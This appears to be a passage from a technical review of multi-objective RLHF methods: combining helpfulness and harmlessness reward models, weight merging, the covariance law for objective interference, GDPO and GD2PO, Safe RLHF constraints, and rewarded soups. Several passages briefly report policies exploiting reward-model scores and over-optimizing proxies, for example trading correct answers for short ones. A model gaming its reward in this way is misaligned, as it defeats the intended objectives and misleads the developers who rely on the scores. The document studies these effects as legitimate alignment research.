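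Wang and colleagues tested their transformed sum with two small reward models, one trained on the helpful and one on the harmless part of Anthropic's preference data. In the simplest test, they drew up to 191 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. That response won if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums, and the responses it selected had more similar scores on the two objectives. It also won when they trained a policy on the combined score. The test favours the method somewhat, because a win requires doing well on both objectives, which the transformed sum is designed to reward, and because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the small ones.

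The reference response has to suit the prompt. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than the raw reward, because the arbitrary constant C(x) then determines which prompts saturate. Subtracting a reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, because the reference cancels as shown above. Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference only for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained small models to predict the mean and spread of the scores, which let them estimate any percentile.

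These references implicitly weight the objectives. A lower reference for helpfulness makes that score saturate sooner, which shifts the emphasis to harmlessness. When training a policy on both objectives, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile because the best weighted sum had also slightly favoured helpfulness.

The transform also does not correct for uncertain annotators. If the reference values for responses A and B are 1.0 on helpfulness and 0.7 on harmlessness, A has a 33% chance of being good on both and B has a 27% chance. The transform reduces A's advantage to 1.2 to 1, from 3.7 to 1 under the plain sum, but A still wins. If B's lead of 0.7 on harmlessness reflects a serious danger in A that many annotators missed, only a larger weight on harmlessness or better labels will correctly rank B above A.

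### One mixed reward model or several

A developer can avoid combining scores by training one reward model on both kinds of comparison, but the proportion of each kind in the data then determines how the model weighs helpfulness against harmlessness. Suppose annotators judge A against B sometimes for helpfulness, where 88% prefer A, and sometimes for harmlessness, where 33% do. If three quarters of the labels are for helpfulness, A wins 74% of all comparisons and the model learns to score it about 1.1 points higher than B. If only a quarter are, A wins 47% and scores slightly lower. The preferred response switches when helpfulness makes up 31% of the labels. In practice the two datasets contain different prompts, so the prompt partly indicates which standard applies, but the proportions still influence borderline cases.

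According to Wang and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who collected the data trained a single reward model on both the helpfulness and harmlessness parts, found that policies exploited its harmlessness scores, and changed the proportion of helpfulness data to compensate. With separate reward models, they could have changed the models' relative weights instead.

Tanwar and Atanasova argue that mixing also damages the network internally. They built reward models from six language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each kind of training. Retention, the share of the single-objective models' correct judgments that the mixed model keeps, averaged about 0.6 but ranged from 0.96 on one set of ordinary instructions to 0.24 on some adversarial comparisons.

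To find a cause, Tanwar and Atanasova ranked neurons by their average activation on each kind of data and kept the top tenth. The helpfulness and harmlessness models shared about half of the selected neurons, compared with 30% for random selections. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

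They also zeroed each single-objective model's own top neurons. This lowered its accuracy on its own objective, by 12 points for harmlessness and 7 for helpfulness, and often raised its accuracy on the other. They conclude that these neurons suppress the opposing objective. Much of this has a simpler explanation. The helpfulness model was right on only 0.2% of one set of dangerous requests, so almost any damage that made its scores less informative would raise its accuracy there toward chance. That accuracy rose to 14%, while its accuracy on harmless requests that should be answered fell from 91% to 70%.

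A further experiment by Tanwar and Atanasova is more persuasive. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from each single-objective model into the mixed model and recorded whether the two transplants changed accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. Damage alone would not make the average negative. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, close to the 0.09 for random neurons, so the evidence for conflict in the shared neurons is clear only for harmlessness.

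The table below shows the reported accuracies, averaged over tasks, to help assess whether this conflict makes the mixed model worse. The last two columns show XSTest, a benchmark that contains both requests a model should refuse and harmless requests that sound alarming.

| Reward model | 17 helpfulness tasks | 8 safety tasks | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
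| Helpfulness only | 51% | 31% | 12% | 91% |
| Harmlessness only | 44% | 71% | 99% | 6% |
| Mixed | 50% | 61% | 86% | 64% |

The mixed model scores almost the same as the helpfulness model on helpfulness tasks, and falls between the helpfulness and harmlessness models on safety. The proportions of the training data could explain much of this. The full dataset has about 161,000 pairs, of which about 42,000 concern harmlessness, so roughly three quarters of the mixed model's training data concerned helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova used only this mix. Repeating the experiment with equal amounts of helpfulness and harmlessness data would show how much of the result comes from the proportions and how much from competition between the objectives.

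The XSTest columns also show a problem with retention as a measure. The harmlessness model nearly always prefers the refusal and the helpfulness model nearly always prefers the answer, so one of them is right almost every time, yet neither can tell safe requests from unsafe ones. They average 52% and 51% across the two columns, while the mixed model averages 75%. Retention counts the mixed model's mistakes as lost ability, even though that model has learned to make this distinction and the other two have not.

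Model size may also affect how much accuracy the mixed model loses. In the SmolLM2 family, its accuracy on held-out preference data was about 6 points below the single-objective models' at 135 million parameters, 4 points below at 360 million and 1 point below at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 family showed no such steady improvement, so these results only suggest that larger reward models lose less.

For most developers, control is the stronger argument for separate models. They can inspect each score, correct one dataset without disturbing the other and change the weight given to each score in minutes. The drawback is having an extra model to run. A compromise is to train one network with a separate output for each attribute, as Lou and colleagues did with an 8-billion-parameter model, and combine the outputs at the end. The objectives still share neurons, but the weights used to combine them stay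 visible.

### Averaging the weights of reward models

Merging offers another way to avoid running several reward models. Most of the early work, from 2024, did not combine different values. In WARM, for example, Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models on the same preference data, varying the settings and data order, and averaged their weights. They found that the merged model was at least as accurate as the average of its parts. Each run had memorized different mislabelled examples, and averaging the weights weakened those memories but kept what the runs had in common. Averaging the models' predictions did not have this benefit. On summarization, a policy trained with the merged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. In late 2026, Zhang and colleagues listed WARM among several techniques for keeping reward models reliable, alongside retraining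 them as the policy changes and searching for responses that fool them.

In *DogeRM*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) merged a general reward model with language models fine-tuned for mathematics or code. They took a weighted average of the main layers, with a weight of 0.35 on the specialist model, and kept the reward model's final scoring layer. Accuracy on the mathematics part of the benchmark RewardBench rose from 68.2% to 85.2%, but fell from 47.6% to 44.7% on difficult chat comparisons and from 44.6% to 43.8% on safety. Larger weights on the specialist eventually reduced accuracy on mathematics too. The merge adds knowledge to one reward model rather than adding a second value. It also changes the reward scale, so any standardization done beforehand is out of date. As the specialist's weight increased, the average gap between the scores of good and bad answers first grew and then shrank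 in mathematics, and shrank throughout in code.

Averaging can also fail when the models share both their data and their objective. Lou and colleagues merged pairs of reward models that differed only in their random seed. Merging improved the ordinary version, which outputs one number per attribute, and a version that learned ratings by regression on random samples from its own predicted distribution. It made a version trained to model the whole distribution of ratings worse, so they left that version unmerged. They suggest, without testing it, that merging adds noise to the weights and that the version trained on samples had already learned to tolerate noise.

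A more recent method gets the diversity from a single training run. Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, copy each selected feed-forward layer of a language model into eight "experts", one of which is always active, and train the result on preference data. They then average the experts back into an ordinary reward model. The always-active expert gets a weight of 0.75, and a calibration step on 1,000 comparisons sets the other weights. When they trained policies against a 1.1-billion-parameter version, a larger reward model generally rated the results above those from WARM and from three kinds of ensemble. However, their ordinary reward model was a weak baseline. It judged 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons correctly, which is worse than guessing, and the merged model reached 57.6%. Tanwar and Atanasova's 135-million-parameter helpfulness model, with an eighth of the parameters but far more training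 data, reached 70% on comparisons from the same source.

*Merge and Guide* (2025) provides the closest evidence on merging different values. It merges value models that steer a language model as it generates text. The merged model achieved about the same expected reward as a weighted combination of the separate models' predictions. On a trade-off involving harmlessness, the two approaches had nearly identical frontiers, and the merged model took much less compute to run.

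A merge that approximates a weighted sum this closely also reproduces its faults. In the simplest case, where two reward models share all their layers except a linear scoring layer, averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the raw scores. Response A then scores 1.6 and response B scores 0.95, so A ranks higher, as it did under the plain sum. To get the standardized result, the developer would have to rescale each scoring layer before merging. When the other layers differ too, rescaling no longer guarantees the intended balance, so the developer has to compare the merged scores with the intended combination on new pairs of responses.

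## Training one model on several rewards

After choosing how to combine the rewards, developers usually train one policy on the combined score. That score normally rises, but some individual objectives may not. For instance, a model can become more concise and better organized while getting more answers wrong. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) derives a rule that predicts which objectives rise and which fall in a small update.

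### The covariance law

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the policy's current probability of giving response y, and let s(y) be that response's combined score. If an update maximizes the average score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy, the new policy has the familiar exponential form:

p⁺(y) = p(y) · exp(ηs(y)) / (average of exp(ηs))

The step size η takes the place of 1/β. For small η, exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs, so

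p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) · [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)]

where s̄ is the current average score. Responses that score above average become more likely and the rest become less likely. Multiplying both sides by r_m(y), the reward on objective m, and adding up over all responses gives the change in that objective:

change in average r_m ≈ η · [average of r_m·s − (average of r_m)(average of s)] = η · Cov(r_m, s)

An objective improves if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on that objective, and declines if they tend to score badly. This prediction has an error of order η². With many prompts, the change depends on the covariance between the two scores within each prompt, averaged over prompts.

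For a weighted sum, s = Σ wⱼrⱼ, the covariance splits into separate terms:

Cov(r_m, s) = w_m · Var(r_m) + Σ wⱼ · Cov(r_m, rⱼ), summing over the other objectives j

The first term always helps objective m, and the other terms hurt it where rewards conflict. Each reward's effect depends on its spread as well as its weight, so differences in score scale cause problems here too.

Suppose a policy can answer a mathematics question with either a good answer, which is correct but long, or a bad answer, which is wrong but short and tidy. The rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity have equal weights. The policy starts with a 50% chance of giving each answer, and the step size is 1.

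| | Good answer | Bad answer | Average at the start | Covariance with combined score | Average after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.025 | 0.12 |
| Conciseness | 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 | +0.020 | 0.90 |
| Clarity | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.0125 | 0.94 |
| Combined score | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.62 | +0.0025 | 0.65 |

Accuracy has a variance of 0.25 and covariances of −0.2 with conciseness and −0.125 with clarity. These three numbers average −0.025, and the first step lowers accuracy by that amount. The bad answer scores 0.1 higher than the good one, so each step raises its log-odds by 0.1. After 20 steps its probability is 88%, and accuracy has fallen to 0.12. If accuracy had more than 39% of the total weight, the good answer would score higher and training would favour it.

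The loss of accuracy here is a trade-off, since the bad answer is the better of the two under equal weights. Now suppose there is a third answer that is correct, concise and clear, with rewards of (1, 0.9, 1), and that the policy initially gives it only one time in a thousand. Accuracy still falls at first, to 0.27 after 13 steps, then recovers to 0.94 by step 30 as the third answer takes over. This calculation assumes that every update accounts for all possible answers, but a real training run uses only samples. With eight samples per step, a run has about a 10% chance of drawing the third answer at least once in 13 steps if that answer stays at its starting probability. If the run never draws it, the policy settles on the bad answer, and the loss of accuracy is interference because a better model exists for the same reward weights.

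### The same rewards on different models

Lu and Jiang used small language models to test nine established methods for combining objectives. Five combine rewards, for example with fixed equal weights, weights that change during training, or a smoothed minimum. The other four combine gradients, the directions in which each objective alone would change the network.

The main test used mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, with three rewards, each either 0 or 1. Accuracy checks the final answer. Clarity requires an answer in the expected format and at least two list items or words such as "first" and "then". Conciseness requires a response shorter than the average of all training responses so far, so the standard gets stricter as responses get shorter.

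Lu and Jiang trained each of three models once with each of the nine methods and once with a tenth that they designed, for 30 runs in total. They count an objective as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than noise and more than 15% of its range while another objective improves. 19 runs showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19. Like other measures of a see-saw effect, this one doesn't distinguish interference from a trade-off.

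The starting model mattered more than the method. Eighteen of the 19 cases of interference occurred on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives, and only fixed equal weights showed interference. Larger models showed a similar difference, with accuracy falling from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B but rising from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B. The rewards alone therefore can't explain the interference.

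Fixed equal weights avoided the extreme response lengths that two more elaborate methods produced on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions. The smoothed minimum led to one-token responses, and the other method led to responses of the maximum length.

To check whether accuracy falls simply because reinforcement learning is unstable, Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each objective alone.

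| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

Accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak when it was the only objective and by 0.141 when the model trained on all three, so instability explains less than half of the decline. It is less clear how much of the rest is interference. The average of the three scores is 0.77 for the jointly trained model and 0.68 for the accuracy-only model, which suggests that giving up some accuracy for brevity improves the equally weighted score. The averages are only roughly comparable, because each run measures conciseness against its own past responses.

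A common way to check for conflict between objectives is to compare their gradients, since gradients that point in opposite directions suggest that improving one objective worsens another. Lu and Jiang found almost no opposition between the gradients, even on models where accuracy fell, so this check would have missed the loss of accuracy.

### Declines without a warning

The covariance law did better than the gradient check in some cases. On IFEval, one reward measures helpfulness by word count, up to 150 words. Its covariance with the combined score was close to zero on average and negative for 42% of prompts. Helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value, and instruction following rose by 0.19.

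On XSum, a news summarization dataset, the law did not usefully predict the decline in coverage, the share of the reference summary that the model's summary reproduces. Coverage fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, yet its average covariance was slightly positive, and only 1.9% of prompts had a negative one. There were also almost no negative covariances when accuracy on MATH-500 fell from its peak, or when the share of working programs on MBPP, a set of short coding tasks, fell from 0.565 to 0.424.

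Lu and Jiang attribute these misses to the law being local, meaning that it describes one small step, not the outcome of training. That can't be the whole explanation. If the covariance were positive before every step and every step were small enough, the objective would rise each time and could not fall overall. There are several other possible causes. An average over the whole run can hide a brief decline, and coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps. Real steps may be too large for the approximation. The derivation also lets the policy change its response to each prompt independently, whereas a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that shortens one summary may shorten others where brevity does more harm.

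To explain the differences between models, Lu and Jiang turn to a condition on the whole course of training, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

½ · ‖gradient of V‖² ≥ μ · (V* − V)

Here V is the expected combined score and V* is its maximum. If μ is positive, the gradient can't vanish while V is below V*, so training doesn't stall. Their lower bound on μ is small if the policy rarely gives the best response (as with the correct, concise and clear answer in the example above), if that response has a low score, or if the gradients from different tokens cancel. They could not turn this analysis into a practical test because the quantities involved take too much computation for a large model. Even when μ is positive, one objective can fall while the combined score reaches its maximum.

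### Raising the weight of a weak objective

COVER, Lu and Jiang's own method, uses the covariance to adjust the weights during training. For each objective it keeps a moving average c̄ of the covariance between the reward and the strength of the update on each response. If c̄ is below a chosen target c*, the objective's weight w grows:

log w ← log w + (learning rate) · max(0, c* − c̄)

A positive target lets COVER react before the covariance turns negative. Weights never decrease, but an objective's share of the total weight falls when another objective's weight increases.

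On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, setting COVER's covariance target for accuracy to 0.40 raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 but lowered conciseness from 0.959 to 0.859. Accuracy also fell less from its peak, by 0.101 instead of 0.149. Targets of 0.15 or lower did no better than fixed weights. The covariance for accuracy was normally between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached the higher targets, and COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step, to 74% of the total. At its best setting, COVER was therefore mostly a schedule for giving accuracy more weight, which a developer could write by hand.

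Lu and Jiang compared COVER with fixed weights on IFEval. With the weights fixed at their COVER averages, the model scored 0.676 on instruction following and 0.764 on helpfulness, compared with 0.714 and 0.729 when COVER varied the weights. The timing of the changes may matter, but these differences are not much larger than the variation between runs.

COVER works best on gradual declines. On MBPP it reduced the fall in working programs from 0.141 to 0.090, but again made conciseness worse. It didn't help on XSum, where coverage ended at 0.053. The weight on coverage had reached only 35% of the total by step 10, when much of the damage had already happened. On Qwen2.5-7B only the lowest target tested, 0.10, reliably helped. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective while worsening another, so its gains look more like a different trade-off than a removal of interference.

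### Normalizing each reward before adding

Many training methods transform the combined score before using it, so it matters whether the rewards are combined before or after that step. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and gives each one an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

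*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows that adding rewards before normalizing them discards information. Suppose two responses to a prompt are each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, their totals are 0 and 1 and their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results and then rescales them across the whole batch. Before that last step, the advantages are ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so meeting both criteria counts for more.

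GDPO does not resolve conflicts between rewards. If three responses score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second, GDPO with equal weights gives no signal, because the two normalized rewards are exact opposites and add to zero. Liu and colleagues describe this group but state that GDPO would keep a signal that GRPO loses.

The method can make a conflict worse. When a group contains only two responses, every normalized reward is ±0.71, however large the original difference, so the sum depends only on the weights and on which response scores higher on each reward. In the earlier example with a good and a bad mathematics answer, conciseness and clarity together outweigh accuracy by two to one. Accuracy would need more than 50% of the weight to reverse the update, compared with 39% under the plain sum.

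In practice, GDPO has usually done better than GRPO. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and one for the right format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so some of this gain may come from putting the rewards on a common scale. When they tried another proposed remedy, subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the model produced no correctly formatted responses.

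A second experiment rewarded correct mathematics answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Length was much easier to learn than correctness. Both methods earned nearly the maximum reward for length within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped and then recovered. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong responses on AIME, a competition mathematics test, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

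Changing the reward worked better. In the conditional version, a response earns the length reward only if its answer is correct. The table shows results on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model.

| Training | Correct answers | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
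| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The covariance law explains why this helps. A short wrong answer no longer gets a reward for being short, so the length reward tends to rise with correctness rather than fall. In the two-answer example, making conciseness and clarity conditional on accuracy lowers the bad answer's score from 0.67 to 0 and changes accuracy's covariance with the combined score from −0.025 to +0.14. A developer could likewise reward helpfulness only in responses that pass a harmlessness threshold. However, a model that rarely meets the condition learns little about the other objective.

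Other researchers soon adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) describes using it to train a model that writes prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) describes using it for a search agent.

### Leaving out the samples on which rewards disagree

Even after separate normalization, a response may have an advantage of +1.0 on one reward and −0.9 on another. The sum of 0.1 looks like mild approval, though the two rewards disagree strongly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, remove such responses from the update. Their strict rule drops any response whose advantages have opposite signs. A softer rule measures how much of the signal survives the addition:

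|Σ wᵢAᵢ| / Σ |wᵢAᵢ|

Here Aᵢ is the advantage on reward i and wᵢ is its weight. The ratio is 1 when all the advantages have the same sign and 0 when they cancel. With the threshold at 0.8, a response with advantages of 1.0 and −0.9 has a ratio of 0.05 and is dropped, while one with 1.2 and −0.1 has a ratio of 0.85 and is kept. GD2PO also scales each prompt's update by the share of responses it keeps.

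The method works well on the question about household chemicals. The full answer scores above average on helpfulness and below average on harmlessness, while the refusal scores the opposite way. Only the careful partial answer scores above average on both, so the strict rule keeps it and drops the other two.

Filtering is more worrying for plainly dangerous requests, because it can remove the examples that teach a model to put safety first. Suppose the policy produces only full answers and refusals, and the developer gives harmlessness three times the weight of helpfulness. GDPO's weighted sum would favour the refusal. The strict rule doesn't use the weights, and it drops both kinds of response. The softer rule also drops both, because the ratio is only 0.5. Harmlessness would need more than nine times the weight of helpfulness to pass a threshold of 0.8.

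Liu and colleagues found small but fairly consistent gains. On tool calling with rewards for correctness and length, the strict rule beat GDPO by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on three models, though the standard deviations across five runs ranged from 1.6 to 6.4 points. With a third reward for format, the softer rule gave the highest accuracy, possibly because three rewards often conflict slightly without cancelling each other out.

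They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on a helpfulness and a harmlessness reward model. The average score was 5.43 with GRPO, 5.60 with GDPO and 5.70 with the strict rule, and both objectives improved. The same reward models supplied the training signal and the test scores, so this result can't show whether people would prefer the responses. Disagreement between the rewards lasted throughout this training but often faded early in tool calling. Liu and colleagues point out that the best threshold may vary between tasks and models.

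### Setting limits instead of weights

A developer may find it easier to set a limit on harm than to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a training method based on such a limit. It uses one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness. Annotators compared responses on each quality separately and also labelled each response safe or unsafe. These labels set the zero point of the cost scale, so that harmful responses should score above zero and harmless ones below.

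Annotators also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%).

Training then maximizes average helpfulness while keeping average cost plus a safety margin d at or below zero. The usual technique is to subtract a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

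average helpfulness − λ · (average cost + d)

The policy learns to increase this quantity. Meanwhile, λ rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, updates the logarithm of λ so that λ stays positive.

In the chemicals example, suppose the developer requires an average harmlessness of at least 1.5, with β at 1. The weight on harmlessness settles at about 1.55 times the weight on helpfulness. The policy then gives the full answer 10% of the time, the partial answer 61% and the refusal 29%. Fixing the weight at 1.55 from the start would have produced the same policy. In this idealized setting, limits make the choice easier to state but don't make any new policies possible.

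Dai and colleagues nevertheless found that their adjustable multiplier worked better in practice than a fixed weight on the cost. They tested seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one objective, and even weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. Changing the weight during training may have helped, or the multiplier may simply have reached a better weight than the seven they tested.

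Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the final model more helpful. Each round added new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the constraint was not the only cause of these improvements.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still produce harmful responses. If 20% of responses have a cost of +2 and 80% have a cost of −1, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero even though one response in five is harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists successors that address this, including one with a high-confidence safety guarantee and one that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost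 while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes enforcing the limit with a fixed penalty.

Limits can also guard against trusting a reward model too far. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for each reward's *proxy point*, the value beyond which a higher reward goes with worse responses. They trained GPT-2 on everyday dialogue with two rewards, one for word overlap with a reference reply and one for matching its intent, such as asking a question. As training raised either reward, an average of other text measures, used in place of human judgement, rose at first and then fell.

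Moskovitz and colleagues found that the best stopping point for each reward, its proxy point, changed when they considered the two rewards together, because the rewards were correlated. A proxy point that a developer measures for a helpfulness model alone may therefore be wrong once training adds a second reward model. They estimated a joint proxy point and trained policies to reach it while staying as close as possible to the original model. If training only requires each reward to reach at least its proxy point, a reward can still drift past that point as training raises the others. An exact target prevents this, but training must then keep adjusting the multiplier. Finding the proxy points takes several training runs or a search within one run, and both require a trusted measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later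 used the approach as a baseline with a single learned reward model, and chose the most cautious proxy point from repeated runs.

Setting a limit doesn't ensure that training meets it. The convergence guarantees for multipliers are strongest when the problem is convex, and training a language model's weights is not a convex problem. In Lu and Jiang's IFEval experiment, the version with multipliers had the best instruction following of the ten methods, at 0.755, but missed its conciseness limit of 0.85, scoring 0.582. The target may be part of the reason, since it requires most responses to be shorter than the average so far, which becomes hard once their length stops falling. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same method was slightly more accurate than COVER, at 0.44 against 0.42, but its responses were three to four times as long.

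## Combining models trained on different rewards

A developer who trains one policy on several rewards has to set the balance between them at training time. The developer can postpone this decision by training a separate policy for each reward and then combining the policies, either by averaging their weights or by multiplying their output probabilities as they generate text.

### Averaging the weights

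Rewarded soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, averages the parameters of policies that were each trained on one reward. Varying the proportions, λ₁ and λ₂, gives a range of models from two training runs. The developer can choose the proportions on validation examples or, more simply, set them to the desired reward weights. On image captioning, Rame and colleagues found that the simpler option came close to the best average.

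The shared starting point matters even when two models behave identically. An attention layer multiplies "queries" by "keys", so reversing the sign of both doesn't change its output. Shi and colleagues reversed these signs in the last two layers of one of two fine-tuned models. That model behaved as before, but its average with the other model became noticeably worse. Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training, which could have let the weights drift further apart, but rewarded soups with a shared start still worked.

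The original language experiments, from 2023, used LLaMA-7B with LoRA adapters. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news summaries, the areas were 0.367 for rewarded soups and 0.340 for policies retrained on weighted sums of the rewards. On Reddit posts, they were 1.176 and 1.186, respectively. Averaging also worked for image generation and for a simulated walking humanoid.

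Many of these tests involved little conflict. For technical questions, film reviews and general assistance, the reward models all scored answers for adequacy and differed mainly in their architecture and training. Averaging did worse relative to retraining when the rewards were less alike. In captioning, for instance, retraining was better when one of the rewards was METEOR, a measure of word overlap that also counts synonyms. Training on METEOR made the other captioning scores worse. Rame and colleagues expect worse results when rewards directly oppose each other, because the specialists' weights end up further apart and the rewards are sensitive to different weights.

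### When the average misses the best model

A model with only two weights, x and y (here not a prompt and a response), shows how this sensitivity matters. Suppose objective A's penalty is x² + 9y² and objective B's is 9(x − 1)² + (y − 1)². The specialist for A then has weights (0, 0), and the specialist for B has weights (1, 1).

Every average of the two specialists has the form (t, t), with a total penalty of 10t² + 10(1 − t)². Its minimum is 5.0, at t = ½. If x and y can vary separately, the lowest total is 1.8, at x = 0.9 and y = 0.1.

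| Model | Weights | Penalty on A | Penalty on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for A | (0, 0) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Specialist for B | (1, 1) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Best average | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Best model for the total | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Objective B is nine times as sensitive to x as A is, and A is nine times as sensitive to y as B is. The best model therefore sets x close to B's optimum and y close to A's. Averaging can't do this because it applies the same λ to both weights. It leaves a penalty of 2.5 on each objective, of which 0.9 comes from the trade-off between the objectives and 1.6 from interference.

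The average minimizes the total penalty if the two penalties have the same curvature. If B's penalty were (x − 1)² + 9(y − 1)², the midpoint's total penalty would still be 5.0, but no other model would have a lower total. The whole loss would then come from the trade-off between the two rewards, even though the merged model's scores would be the same as before.

If one objective is more sensitive to every parameter by the same factor, the best model is still an average, but an uneven one. With penalties of x² + y² and 9(x − 1)² + 9(y − 1)², the total penalty is again 5.0 at the midpoint, but it falls to 1.8 with 90% of the weight on B's specialist. Choosing λ on validation examples would find this improvement, whereas copying the equal reward weights would give the midpoint.

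Rame and colleagues prove a bound on the loss for quadratic rewards in which each weight contributes separately. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures for any single weight. Let D be the amount by which each specialist beats the other on its own reward, assuming that this is the same for both. With equal reward weights, the bound simplifies to

shortfall in the average reward ≤ (D/4) · ((M − 1)/(M + 1))²

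In the example, M is 9 and D is 10, so the bound is 1.6. Averaging loses exactly that much, so the example is a worst case for its curvature ratio. If M were 2, averaging could lose at most 0.28. However, curvature is hard to compute for a network with billions of weights.

A common test of a merge is whether the averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the specialists do on average, a property called *linear mode connectivity*. The merged model in the example passes this test, with a penalty of 2.5 on each objective against the specialists' average of 5, yet it is far from the best model. A front can therefore rise above the straight line between two specialists without being close to the Pareto front. Rame and colleagues treat linear mode connectivity and Pareto optimality as separate hypotheses.

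Averaging causes a further problem in networks with more than one layer. Shi and colleagues construct a two-layer network in which three specialists each use a different hidden unit. Averaging multiplies a specialist's weights by λ in both layers, so its contribution to the output is scaled by λ². When λ is one third, the specialist has a ninth of its original effect. They prove that for some reward weights, no choice of λ in this network gives the optimal policy.

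### Moving the end points closer together

One remedy is to make the specialists less specialized. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, train each policy on a mixture of all the rewards, with one reward dominant. For two rewards, the first policy might train on 0.7R₁ + 0.3R₂ and the second on 0.3R₁ + 0.7R₂. A user who gives the rewards weights μ₁ and μ₂ then gets an average whose coefficients solve

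0.7λ₁ + 0.3λ₂ = μ₁ and 0.3λ₁ + 0.7λ₂ = μ₂

In the two-weight example, the mixed penalties are lowest at about (0.79, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.21). The even average of these two points has a penalty of 1.81, almost the same as the best possible 1.8. The method does less well at the extremes. For a user who cares only about A, the equations give coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75, and the resulting model has a penalty of 0.50 on A, compared with zero for the original specialist.

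Xie and colleagues chose the dominant share from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by running a fifth of the training with each. They compared methods by hypervolume, the area a front covers, where larger is better. On helpfulness against harmlessness, Bone Soups scored 1.24 and rewarded soups scored 1.06. On two rewards for Reddit summaries, the scores were 1.12 and 0.61. The gains were smaller when they trained a T5 model to answer questions at length, for example 0.35 against 0.28 for factuality and relevance. The coefficients also matter, since merging the same policies without the correction for mixed rewards did worse than rewarded soups on one of three pairs of objectives.

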